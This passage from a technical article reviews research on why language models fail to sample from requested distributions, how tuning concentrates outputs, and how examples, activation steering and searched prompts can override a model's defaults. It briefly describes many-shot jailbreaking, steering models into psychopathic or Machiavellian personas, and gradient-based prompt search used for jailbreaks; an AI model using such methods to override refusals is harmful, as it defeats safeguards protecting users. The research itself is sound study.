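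The instruction affected which answer GPT-4o gave, but not how often it gave that answer. With no target in the prompt, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls, and it did the same when the target was 70% A. When Jang, Kim and Lee swapped the target to 30% A and 70% B, it answered B in all 200.

A 70/30 split needs a logit gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 nats, between the two options. The gap was 6.5 nats without the instruction, so the instruction had to shrink it by about 5.65 nats. Instead, the gap grew to 14.75 nats with the instruction.

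A higher temperature would in principle fix this, since it divides the gap. Reducing a gap of 14 nats to 0.85 would take a temperature of 14 / 0.85, or about 16.5, and reducing the measured gap of 14.75 would take about 17.4. OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2, at which B would still appear only about once in 1,600 calls. A temperature of 17 would also be useless unless a program discarded every token except A and B, because a nonsense token 20 nats below A would end up only 1.2 nats below it, and the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of such tokens. The right temperature also depends on the target. For the skewed five-option target, Jang, Kim and Lee calculate that it would be at least 56.

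### Random numbers and newer models

Requests for a uniformly random choice did little better. GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls when asked for an integer from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% when the range was 1 to 10. When asked to flip a coin, it answered heads 85% of the time. When told not to pick 42, it avoided it in all 200 calls but gave 37 in 52% of them. Unlike many of Rana's bans on strong default words, this ban worked, but the probability moved to another number instead of spreading out.

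GPT-4o dates from 2024, so Jang, Kim and Lee repeated the tests on five other models. The last column averages the errors on five targets: a fair coin, a 70/30 split and three distributions over five options. A model that always gave the most likely answer would have an average error of 0.54.

| Model | Favourite integer, 1 to 100 | Its share | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 0.52 |
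| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 0.29 |

GPT-5.4 is clearly better. It produced 59 different integers in 200 calls, where a perfect sampler would produce about 87, and in one run of a 70/30 request it gave the 70% answer 77% of the time. But it still missed most of the targets by a wide margin. All of these models now have successors, so the table doesn't show how the best current models behave. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports similar failures in Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which favoured certain values when asked to draw from uniform and bell-shaped distributions.

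### One percentage point

GPT-4o's behaviour on the 70/30 target doesn't show what happens when the two options are nearly equal. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) tested this by asking models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, varying p from 0 to 100% and making 100 separate calls at each value. A model that followed the instruction would answer "1" in about p of its calls. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead answered "0" almost every time when p was below 50% and "1" almost every time when p was above 50%. At a target of 45%, for example, it answered "1" in only 2% of calls. Setting the temperature to 2, the highest value allowed, made almost no difference, and the seven other models tested also switched abruptly from "0" to "1" as p increased.

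Yang and Zhang then measured the models' own preferences, using 11 pairs of words and a target of 50% for each word. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred some words, including "sun" over "moon" and "human" over "alien", and slightly preferred whichever word came first. When they lowered the target for the first word to 49%, Gemini never chose that word in any pair, even when it was "sun", which had been its strongest preference when listed first.

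A 49/51 split differs from an even one by only 0.04 nats in log odds, yet this small difference in the target was enough for the instruction to overcome a strong built-in preference. Most of the failures described so far came from instructions too weak to outweigh the prior, as when models completed a proverb with its usual last word. Here the instruction easily outweighs the prior and pushes the log odds far past the requested value. The prior still matters when the target is an even split, because the instruction then favours neither word.

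The models only roughly follow the rule "choose the likelier option". When Yang and Zhang offered three options with targets of 50%, 40% and 10%, the share of the 50% option ranged from 0% to 100% across five models. That option was also listed last and was the token "0", which most of the models had disfavoured in the paired test, so position and wording could explain part of this variation.

### Is one answer each time a reasonable reading?

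A user who asks once receives one answer, and the more common option is a good one. The model can't see its other calls, so it can't check the proportions. In many settings, we would also prefer the same answer every time. If a model is 80% confident that a claim is true, it should answer "probably" whenever someone asks, and a model that answered "no" to every fifth user would be worse. Post-training usually scores each reply separately, which rewards repeating the single best reply. On this view, the models interpret the request as a question about which option is more likely.

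Jang, Kim and Lee tested prompts meant to correct the behaviour. In one, they told GPT-4o what it had produced over 200 runs, said this was far from the target and asked it to produce the target distribution, which left little room for misunderstanding about repeated calls. The average error fell only from 0.52 to 0.47. On the coin it fell from 0.48 to 0.31, but on the 70/30 target it stayed at 0.30, the score for always answering A. Naming the bias and telling the model to counteract it reduced the 70/30 error to 0.13 but raised the error on three of the other four targets. Giving it twenty examples that matched the target had almost no effect.

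Models also fail to randomise when they have worked out that they should. Yang and Zhang gave five models a problem about a piece of RNA that matches two genes, A and B, equally well. So far 1,000 pieces have matched only A and 1,500 only B, and the model has to assign this one so that the final totals reflect the true activity of the genes. All five models reasoned that they should choose A 40% of the time, but then chose B nearly every time.

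The prompt asked for accurate totals, and always choosing B would distort them. If another 1,000 ambiguous pieces arrived and all went to B, gene A's share would fall from 40% to 29%. Choosing B makes sense when the goal is to assign a single piece correctly, because it is right 60% of the time, compared with 52% for randomising 40/60 (0.4² + 0.6²). But the models had already reached the right strategy for the stated goal in their reasoning, so a different reading of the request can't explain their answers.

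Predictability can also cost a player money. In a coin-matching game from the same study, the model wins $1.50 if both players choose heads and $1 if both choose tails. If they differ, it loses $1.50 when it chose heads and $1 when it chose tails. The best strategy against a capable opponent is to choose heads 40% of the time, which breaks even on average. A player who always picks tails, the likelier option, loses $1 a game to an opponent who notices. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 again gave step-like responses as the payoffs changed. Three other models gave more complicated responses that were also wrong.

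The charitable reading therefore applies when the user asks for one answer without mentioning repetition, and nothing depends on repetition. It doesn't apply when the prompt reports 200 earlier runs, or when the model reasons that it should choose an option with 40% probability but never chooses it.

### Describing a distribution

Jang, Kim and Lee also asked GPT-4o to describe each target in a single reply, either as a list of 20 draws or as a set of probabilities. The average error was about 0.03 with either method, compared with about 0.5 for separate draws. They call this a split between what the model "knows" and what it "does".

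The comparison makes description look better than it is, because the prompt already contains the target. A model can score well on the second method by copying the probabilities and leaving the sampling to an ordinary program. The lists were not random either. Across ten lists for the same target, the values came in almost the same order each time, and for the fair coin GPT-4o alternated heads and tails. When the list was limited to one draw, the error returned in full. A low error on these tests shows that the model can read a distribution and write a sequence in the right proportions, which is a different skill from drawing at random.

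Survey questions are a harder test because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Jang, Kim and Lee took 100 questions from Pew Research Center polls, each with a five-point answer scale. In the usual method, sometimes called silicon sampling, GPT-4o answers each question as 100 invented people with specified race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers differed from the real polls by 0.46 on average. When GPT-4o instead estimated the whole distribution in one reply, the error was 0.22. Matching the invented people more closely to the real respondents did not help.

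They also repeated some questions 50 times with the same invented person. In 57 of 100 combinations of person and question, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. The average entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are, was 0.145 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the branching factor, or effective number of options. The branching factor is 2 for a fair coin and was about 1.16 for GPT-4o's survey answers, which were on a five-point scale.

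A real person asked the same question 50 times would also mostly repeat the same answer, so this consistency isn't an error in itself. But six attributes describe a large group of people who disagree. If GPT-4o gives all of them the group's most typical opinion, the pooled result loses the disagreement within each group.

### Where the concentration comes from

Base models are much less prone to settle on one answer. Jang, Kim and Lee compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the same five kinds of target.

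| Model | Base, average error | Instruction-tuned, average error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The tuned Qwen model did no better than one that always gives the most likely answer. The base models weren't reliable either, since all three missed both uneven five-option targets by more than 0.2. But in one case, the tuned version did better than the base version. Llama's tuned version had an error of only 0.02 on the 70/30 target, compared with 0.15 for its base version.

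In OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every stage of its training, the error rose at each stage. It was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after fine-tuning on examples, 0.411 after training on preferences between pairs of answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each stage starts from the previous one, so we can't infer from these figures what any stage would do alone. But more training doesn't always raise the error. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on large amounts of code and other text, without instructions, had an error of 0.168, slightly lower than its base model's.

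The comparison between base and tuned models is weakened by a difference in prompts. Base models often ignore bare instructions, so they received three worked examples first, while the tuned models received none. Jang, Kim and Lee addressed this by keeping the prompt fixed and adding varying fractions of the difference between the tuned and base weights to the base model. As the fraction rose from 0 (the base model) to 1 (the released tuned model), Qwen's error rose from 0.198 to 0.459. At 1.25, it reached 0.519. OLMo-2's first tuning stage produced a similar but smaller rise. The difference in prompts therefore can't account for the whole effect.

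#### An early misattribution

Interest in mode collapse, in which a model settles on a few favoured outputs, goes back to Conjecture's 2022 blog post *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The post reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002, asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, strongly favoured 97, while the original GPT-3 spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before the favoured phrases stopped dominating.

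The post originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce replies that people rate highly. Its author later corrected this and changed the title, which had named RLHF as the cause, after several credible sources explained that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 that way. The observations still stood. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, notes that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, and reports more collapse in that model than under RLHF.

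Later evidence also indicates that fine-tuning on examples is enough to make sampling less accurate. Mistral's developers describe the tuned model in the table as fine-tuned without RLHF, and OLMo-2's error rose at the first stage, before any preference training. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, had also found that an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA 7B sampled less accurately than the original. Putting up to ten examples of the target distribution in the prompt usually reduced the error in their tests. Twenty examples hardly reduced GPT-4o's error, perhaps because its post-training had concentrated the probabilities much more.

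#### A preference for the typical

*Verbalized Sampling*, a paper submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference, offers a reason why preference training in particular would narrow the output. People tend to like familiar, easily read text, so raters may give typical answers a higher score even when the alternatives are just as good. The paper models this as a bonus of α for each nat of log probability that the base model gives an answer. Training also includes a penalty, with strength β, for departing from the base model. The ideal result of such training is then

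p(answer) ∝ p_base(answer)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

If several answers are equally good, only the first factor separates them. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which exaggerates differences in the base model's probabilities, as lowering the temperature does. The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and got 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. With a β of 0.1, chosen here only for illustration, an α of 0.57 gives a γ of 6.7. If one of two equally good jokes were twice as likely as the other under the base model, it would then become about 100 times as likely.

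This can only be part of the explanation. Fine-tuning on examples involves no preference ratings, yet it also raises the sampling error. Pure sharpening would also keep the base model's ranking of answers, but *Mysteries of mode collapse* found that text-davinci-002's ranking of random numbers seemed unrelated to the original GPT-3's.

### Moving the randomness elsewhere

The simplest way to match a stated ratio is to have a program draw the outcome at random. Yang and Zhang mention that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the right proportions when a user explicitly asked them to generate the outcome with code, but published no data on this. The method requires the user to recognise that the task needs randomness and to list the options, which is harder for research ideas than for coin tosses.

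When the options are open-ended, the model can list them itself. Verbalized sampling, from the paper of the same name, replaces "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and their probabilities. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. The gains were larger for more capable models. On the Pew questions, Jang, Kim and Lee found that verbalized sampling had an error of 0.23, about as accurate as their own request for a distribution.

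The method works much less well on a small model. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, tried it on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B, using 100 targets such as the highest of several dice. The median excess error fell only from 0.589 to 0.518, because the probabilities the model wrote down were badly wrong. Excess error is the error minus what a perfect sampler would have with the same number of draws.

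Asking for several draws in one reply without probabilities has a different drawback, because the draws depend on each other. When Yang and Zhang requested two draws per call, the first followed the usual step, and the second tended to compensate for it. With ten draws, the average came close to the target, but the counts varied too little between replies. If "1" has a probability of 15%, 18% of replies with ten independent draws should contain three or more "1"s. The models usually gave exactly one, except for Qwen 3, which gave none in 98.8% of replies. Such lists are fine for an overall average but misleading for anyone who needs independent draws.

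#### Writing a random string first

Misaki and Akiba's method, String Seed of Thought, has the model write out a random string and then calculate its answer from the string. Arabi and colleagues cite it among prompts that can improve sampling. Its advantage is that many biased choices can combine into a nearly fair one. For example, GPT-4o's coin flips land heads 85% of the time. If a model with that bias made ten independent flips and answered A when the number of tails was even, it would answer A with probability (1 + 0.7^10) / 2, or about 51.4%.

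The method's weak point is that the strings may not be independent across calls. If the model writes the same string every time, it also gives the same answer every time. Jang, Kim and Lee found a related problem when they had GPT-4o write down a random number between 0 and 1 and choose A if it was below 0.7. The model applied the rule correctly all 200 times, but its numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it always chose A.

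#### Varying the prompt

A program can also randomise the prompt. For the survey questions, Jang, Kim and Lee varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and where the description of the person appeared, which gave 36 combinations. The error fell from 0.46 to 0.36 with the same number of calls. On a subset of questions, the branching factor rose from 1.16 to about 1.75. Random changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

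Each version of the prompt still tends to produce one fixed answer, but the answer differs between versions. The mixture of these answers isn't guaranteed to match a target. In these tests it moved closer to the real polls, including the differences between Democrats and Republicans, but asking GPT-4o directly for the distribution was still more accurate.

### Training a model to sample

If the probabilities are wrong before decoding starts, a lasting fix has to change them. Reinforcement learning is hard to use for this because it scores individual answers, and no individual answer is wrong. Arabi and colleagues used a method that generates a group of answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. Scoring the group as a whole fails with this method because every answer gets the same score, so the subtraction leaves zero.

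Their solution gives each answer a reward that depends on how common it is in the rest of the group:

reward = 2 × (target probability of the answer − its share among the other answers).

Suppose the target is 70/30 and a group of 64 answers contains 60 As and 4 Bs. For each A, 59 of the other 63 answers are also A, so its reward is 2 × (0.7 − 0.937), or about −0.47. For each B, 3 of the other 63 are also B, so its reward is 2 × (0.3 − 0.048), or about +0.50. Training then makes B more likely until the shares match the target.

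They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B for about an hour on one graphics processor and tested it on types of distribution that were not in the training data. The table compares it with other methods. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval is the earlier benchmark of checkable instructions.

| Method | Median excess error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
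| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reward for rare answers | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The third row is unrealistically favourable, because choosing the best temperature requires knowing the target. Ordinary fine-tuning improved the sampling almost as much as the new reward did, but it seriously damaged the model's other abilities.

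An error of 0.376 on unfamiliar distributions is large. The method did far better close to its training data, where the median error fell from 0.477 to 0.101 on most of the targets. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8% before training and 4.1% after. Separate training on opinion polls and urn draws removed 80% to 92% of the error on new questions of the same kinds and 61% to 72% on book preferences, an unseen task. It also lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points.

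Like the adapters that reduced "not X but Y", this training changes the weights. It does make a later instruction more effective, since the trained model responds to a stated ratio that had little effect on the original model. Arabi and colleagues trained only this one small model, and only on tasks with a fixed list of possible answers.

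## How much evidence an override needs, and which outputs can be reached

Anyone who cannot retrain a model has to work through its input or its internal states, so it would help to know in advance how much evidence a given override needs. Bayesian statistics offers a way to measure that evidence in nats. We can also use control theory, which engineers developed for machines such as autopilots, to ask whether any input could produce the desired output.

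### Adding up evidence

Suppose a model's reply depends on which of two behaviours fits the conversation, its default D or a requested alternative R. Bayes' rule gives

log [P(R | context) / P(D | context)] = log [P(R) / P(D)] + log [P(context | R) / P(context | D)].

The left side is the posterior log odds of R against D, after the model has read the context. The right side adds the prior log odds, from before the model read it, to the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the context is under R than under D. A context that is equally likely under both leaves the odds unchanged, however long it is.

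Suppose the prior odds are a million to one against R. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the log odds of R start at −13.8 nats. If the prompt then gives examples of R that are each about 1.65 times as likely under R as under D, each example adds ln 1.65, or 0.5 nat, and it takes 28 of them to reach even odds. Clearer examples, each 20 times as likely under R, would add 3 nats each, and five would be enough.

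| Examples at 0.5 nat each | Log odds for R (nats) | Probability of R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | −8.8 | 0.015% |
| 20 | −3.8 | 2.2% |
| 24 | −1.8 | 14% |
| 28 | +0.2 | 55% |
| 32 | +2.2 | 90% |
| 36 | +4.2 | 98.5% |

The log odds rise at a constant rate, but the probability reaches only 2% after 20 examples, then rises to 98.5% over the next 16. An experimenter who stopped at 20 would wrongly conclude that examples have no effect on this model. This is one reason to be cautious about flipped-label tests that stop at eight examples.

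Later examples may also add less evidence than earlier ones, since they partly repeat the same information. The next table keeps the first example at 0.5 nat and changes only how the total evidence grows as examples are added.

| Total evidence after N examples | Examples for even odds | Examples for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × N | 28 | 37 |
| 0.5 × N^0.75 | 84 | 123 |
| 0.5 × N^0.5 | 764 | 1,356 |
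| Each example worth 10% less than the last | Never | Never |

In the last row, the sum 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + ... never exceeds 5 nats, so no number of examples can make up a deficit of 13.8 nats. With the same prior and the same first example, an override can therefore take a few examples, take many or be impossible, depending on how quickly the evidence from each further example shrinks.

### Examples and steering in one equation

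*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* applies this arithmetic to real models. Its equation is

log odds of the behaviour = b + γ N^(1−α) + a m.

Here b is the prior log odds, N is the number of examples, γ sets how much evidence they carry, and α sets how quickly the evidence from each further example shrinks. The last term covers activation steering, which changes a model's internal vectors while it runs. The researchers average the vectors at one layer over prompts that show the behaviour, subtract the average over contrasting prompts, and add m times the difference back into the model. The constant a converts m into nats.

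In the equation, examples are evidence and steering is a change to the prior, because steering is equally strong whatever the prompt contains. This assumes that the layer represents the behaviour along a single direction, in which case each further step along it changes the log odds by the same amount.

Since the terms add, steering can replace examples. The log odds reach zero when

N = [−(a m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α)).

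With the invented prior of −13.8 nats and evidence that grows with the square root of N, steering worth 4 nats would cut the number of examples needed from 764 to 386. The equation also implies that a small change in either control can flip the behaviour when the model is close to even odds but has almost no effect otherwise. Similar curves had already appeared in many-shot jailbreaking, where an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of harmful replies until the model stops refusing.

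The main tests used five personas that a chat model normally rejects: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilist, and convinced that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 statements, and the model answered yes or no to whether it would say each one. The researchers gave the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B between 0 and 128 examples of answers in character, tested it at 33 steering strengths, and averaged the results for each combination over 100 random sequences of examples.

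The equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting. Predicting how many examples it takes for the persona to take over is harder, but the correlation was still 0.97, and it was also 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5 7B. The equation also fitted the flipped-label task and Llama 3.1 70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples. It was somewhat less accurate for personas that the model already favoured, such as an interest in science, where the correlation was 0.87.

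These correlations are high, but the held-out data came from the same behaviours as the fitting data. The equation interpolates between measured points, and it can't predict how many examples a new behaviour will need without some measurements of that behaviour. It also describes averages, so individual prompts may depart from the curve. Very strong steering pushed answers towards 50% regardless of the examples, and steering had no clear effect on one small model, Phi-4-mini.

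The equation fits stated instructions less well than it fits examples. Wang's results on redefined words suggest that a definition weakens the old association as well as adding evidence, whereas the equation leaves the prior at full strength.

### Tests of the Bayesian account

An equation can fit a model's behaviour even if the model isn't carrying out Bayesian inference. The theoretical case that models do carry it out comes from an ideal predictor trained on text from hidden Markov models, simple generators in which each word depends on an unseen state. Under certain assumptions, such a predictor performs Bayesian inference when it learns from examples. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that this theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language, though small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can approximate Bayesian predictions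 in controlled tasks.

Coin flips are a convenient test because the right answer is easy to calculate. An observer who starts with no view about a coin's bias should predict heads with probability (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). After 7 heads in 10 flips, that is 8/12, or 67%.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) compared open models with this kind of rule. With no evidence in the prompt, every model favoured heads. When the prompt included a sentence such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time," the base models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever X was. Instruction-tuned models did slightly better, mostly when X was 0 or 100. Replacing the sentence with as few as three sample flips improved the predictions significantly, although even 100 flips did not make them fully match the coin's bias.

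To see how the models updated their predictions, Gupta and colleagues showed them 50 flips from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 from one that lands tails 75% of the time. The standard rule, which weighs all flips equally, described the models' predictions poorly. A modified rule, which multiplies the old counts of heads and tails by a factor d before adding each new flip so that older flips count less, did better. If d is 0.9, the total weight of all past flips levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10 flips' worth.

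| Model | Best-fitting d, base | Flips' worth of memory | Best-fitting d, tuned | Flips' worth of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight and attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors rather than faulty updating. The fitted values suggest a larger fault in the updating. A model with a memory of two flips will change its forecast sharply after a short run of tails, even if fifty earlier flips favoured heads. Some discounting would be reasonable for an observer who suspected that the coin might change, as it did here, but that would not explain why the values vary so much between models. Gupta and colleagues also write that tuned models generally have shorter memories, which is true of only two of the three pairs.

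Newer results from larger models show a different error. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) gave seven instruction-tuned models of 3 to 70 billion parameters 100 coin flips, one per conversation turn, and recorded each model's predicted probability of heads after every flip. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. That overshoot resembles the way tuned models tend to collapse to one answer when asked for a 70/30 split. Putting the same flips into a single prompt also changed the predictions, especially for small models.

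#### Learning from one's own inventions

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test that doesn't require knowing the model's prior. Suppose a model gives heads a 60% chance after seeing 50 coin flips. The model then generates the next 24 flips and forecasts the one after those, and the researchers repeat this many times. The average forecast should still be 60%, because the generated flips add no new information. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Any Bayesian learner has it if it treats the data as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

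A forecast that drifts to 70% would show that the model has treated data it generated itself as evidence. Falck and colleagues call this introspective hallucination.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models, up to GPT-4. When the models were given 50 coin flips and generated 25 more, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Departures were more common when the models generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short texts about patients' symptoms.

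Long runs are a severe test, as they acknowledge, because a small chance of departing from Bayesian behaviour at each step adds up, just as slips do in a long reply. They therefore relied mainly on short runs. Their evidence against exact Bayesian inference is strong for the models they tested, and the structure of language models gives some reason to expect the same result more widely. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that a language model's output depends on the position of tokens in the prompt, which violates exchangeability.

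The log-odds equation can still be useful as an approximation. To estimate how much evidence an override needs, we mainly want to know whether consistent examples push the log odds in the same direction and how quickly their effect weakens. The coin-flip studies support the claim that they push in the same direction. How quickly the effect weakens differs between models and prompt formats, and in models that give little weight to older examples, it also depends on which examples come last. The equation is therefore best seen as a summary of measurements, with constants that have to be estimated again for each model and task.

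### Rewards that work like evidence

Post-training changes the prior itself, and a similar formula describes how far. In a common form of reinforcement learning, developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio between the new and old probabilities and equals zero when the two models are the same. The best possible result, or optimal policy, is

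p_tuned(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where y is a reply to prompt x, r is its reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two replies to the same prompt, Z cancels:

log [p_tuned(a) / p_tuned(b)] = log [p_ref(a) / p_ref(b)] + (r(a) − r(b)) / β.

The difference in reward, divided by β, plays the same role as the log-likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. *Verbalized Sampling* explains typical answers with a special case of this, in which the reward includes a bonus for text that is probable under the base model.

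Suppose the reference model gives reply b a million times the probability of reply a, and the reward is 1 for a and 0 for b.

| β | Shift towards a (nats) | Odds afterwards | Probability of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 135,000 to 1 for b | 0.0007% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 45 to 1 for b | 2.2% |
| 0.07 | 14.3 | 1.6 to 1 for a | 62% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 485 to 1 for a | 99.8% |

With a β of 0.1, the tuned model is still more likely to give the reply with zero reward. The two replies would be equally likely only if the reward gap were 1.38, which is impossible if rewards run from 0 to 1. If both replies have the same reward, the odds stay at a million to one for any β. So an output that is rare under the reference stays rare unless its reward is much higher than those of likelier outputs.

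The formula gives the ideal end point, which actual training may not reach. Reinforcement learning can reward only replies the model produces. A reply with a one-in-a-million chance has less than a 10% chance of turning up even once in 100,000 attempts, so training may never reward it. But a developer can remove most of the formula's limit by setting β close to zero.

The formula applies to each prompt separately, which helps explain why instructions can be so effective after training. A prompt that tells the model to answer "London" already makes "London" more likely under the reference model, so a modest reward for following instructions can make it the usual answer. The same reward could not make "London" the usual answer to the plain question.

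### Reachable outputs

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so neither formula completely rules out any output. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter criterion from control theory. An output is reachable from a fixed passage of text if putting at least one prompt in front of the passage makes the model produce that output under greedy decoding. The reachable set contains all such outputs, and a model is controllable, in the strict sense, if every output is reachable from every passage.

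Nobody can check every prompt, so the paper also defines a measure that limits prompt length and allows some failures. For a given collection of passages and target outputs, a model meets this measure if prompts of at most k tokens can reach all but a fraction ε of the targets.

Their theorem concerns a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer in which tokens exchange information. The layer's output at each position combines contributions from the prompt and the fixed passage. If the passage's contribution has a component that points away from the target, the prompt has to cancel it. Each prompt token can contribute only a limited amount, which depends on the layer's weights, the passage and the maximum size of the token vectors. If the unwanted component is larger than k times this limit, no prompt of k tokens can reach the target.

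The theorem gives a condition that guarantees an output is unreachable, but outputs that don't meet it may be unreachable too. The theorem covers one layer rather than a whole model. Its limit grows exponentially with the size of the weights and vectors, so in practice it may exclude very few outputs.

#### Short prompts found by search

In their experiments, Bhargava and colleagues took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. For prompts of four tokens or more, they used the model's gradients to decide which prompt tokens to swap, a method other researchers had applied to jailbreaks.

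In the three base models tested, Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 7B, the search reached the token that actually came next in the passage at least 97% of the time, and the model's 75 most likely tokens at least 85% of the time. With Falcon 7B, it reached 46% of targets drawn evenly from the whole ranking, most of which are very improbable in context.

Some of the least likely tokens became the top choice with prompts of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets that the search reached, a token's original rank hardly affected how long the prompt had to be. This seems to conflict with a simple reading of the log-odds account, in which a less likely output should need more evidence. The two are compatible if tokens found by search carry far more evidence than ordinary text. If a target starts 16 nats behind the top choice and four tokens put it first, each token has moved the log odds by at least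 4 nats on average, eight times as much as an example in the opening calculation.

The 54% of targets that the search missed may still be reachable, because the search tried only a minute fraction of the possible prompts. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, which allows about 10^48 different prompts of ten tokens. The experiments also tested only single-token outputs, and a prompt that forces the first word of a sentence may not control the second.

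### What ordinary requests can reach

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) measured which outputs a model can reach when users make requests in plain language. The method needs no access to the model's weights. The experimenter chooses an attribute that a program can score, such as formality on a scale from 0 to 1, and divides the scale into bins. The experimenter then sends many requests, records the scores of the outputs, and estimates which bins the model can reach.

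The guarantee comes from counting. Suppose there are ten bins, and we want to find every bin that the requests hit at least 5% of the time. The chance of missing one such bin in 104 independent attempts is 0.95^104, or about 0.5%. With ten bins, the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%. In general, the number of attempts must be at least

log(δ / N) / log(1 − p), and no smaller than N,

where N is the number of bins, p is the smallest probability that matters, and δ is the accepted risk of a miss. The method repeats this for many conversation openings and keeps only the bins that it reached from all of them. A second formula gives the number of openings needed to estimate, with stated confidence, what is reachable from at least 90% of openings, for example.

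These calculations require no assumptions about how the model works, but the result holds only for the chosen scoring program, openings and distribution of requests. Even if no tested request reached a score of 0.1, a differently worded one might.

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small chat models for a story of a given formality and then told them over five turns whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples, none of the models covered the full range, and all leaned towards formal text. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, while SmolLM3 3B did not. The feedback often made the models overshoot, even though it stated both the requested score and the story's actual score.

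A model can reach full coverage without doing what it was asked. For example, it could write formal stories when asked for informal ones, and the reverse. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report the gap between the requested and actual scores. For Qwen3 4B with examples, the median error was 0.09. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without examples, the error was about 0.25, not much better than the 0.33 that random scores would give, although coverage had increased steadily with model size.

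Results varied widely between tasks. Gemma 3 4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers and strings of a requested length, but poor at matching a requested formality. Part of that difference may come from the requests themselves, since a user can specify a string of five characters exactly, while "formality 0.3" is defined precisely only by the scoring program.

### Distributions and tokens out of reach

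Even if a model can make any of several tokens the most likely, it may still be unable to produce a particular probability distribution over them. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) generated random target distributions over the whole vocabulary and searched for prompts that would make a model's next-token probabilities match. They tried hard prompts, which consist of real tokens, and soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed directly into the model. Soft prompts give the search more freedom because the numbers need not correspond to any token.

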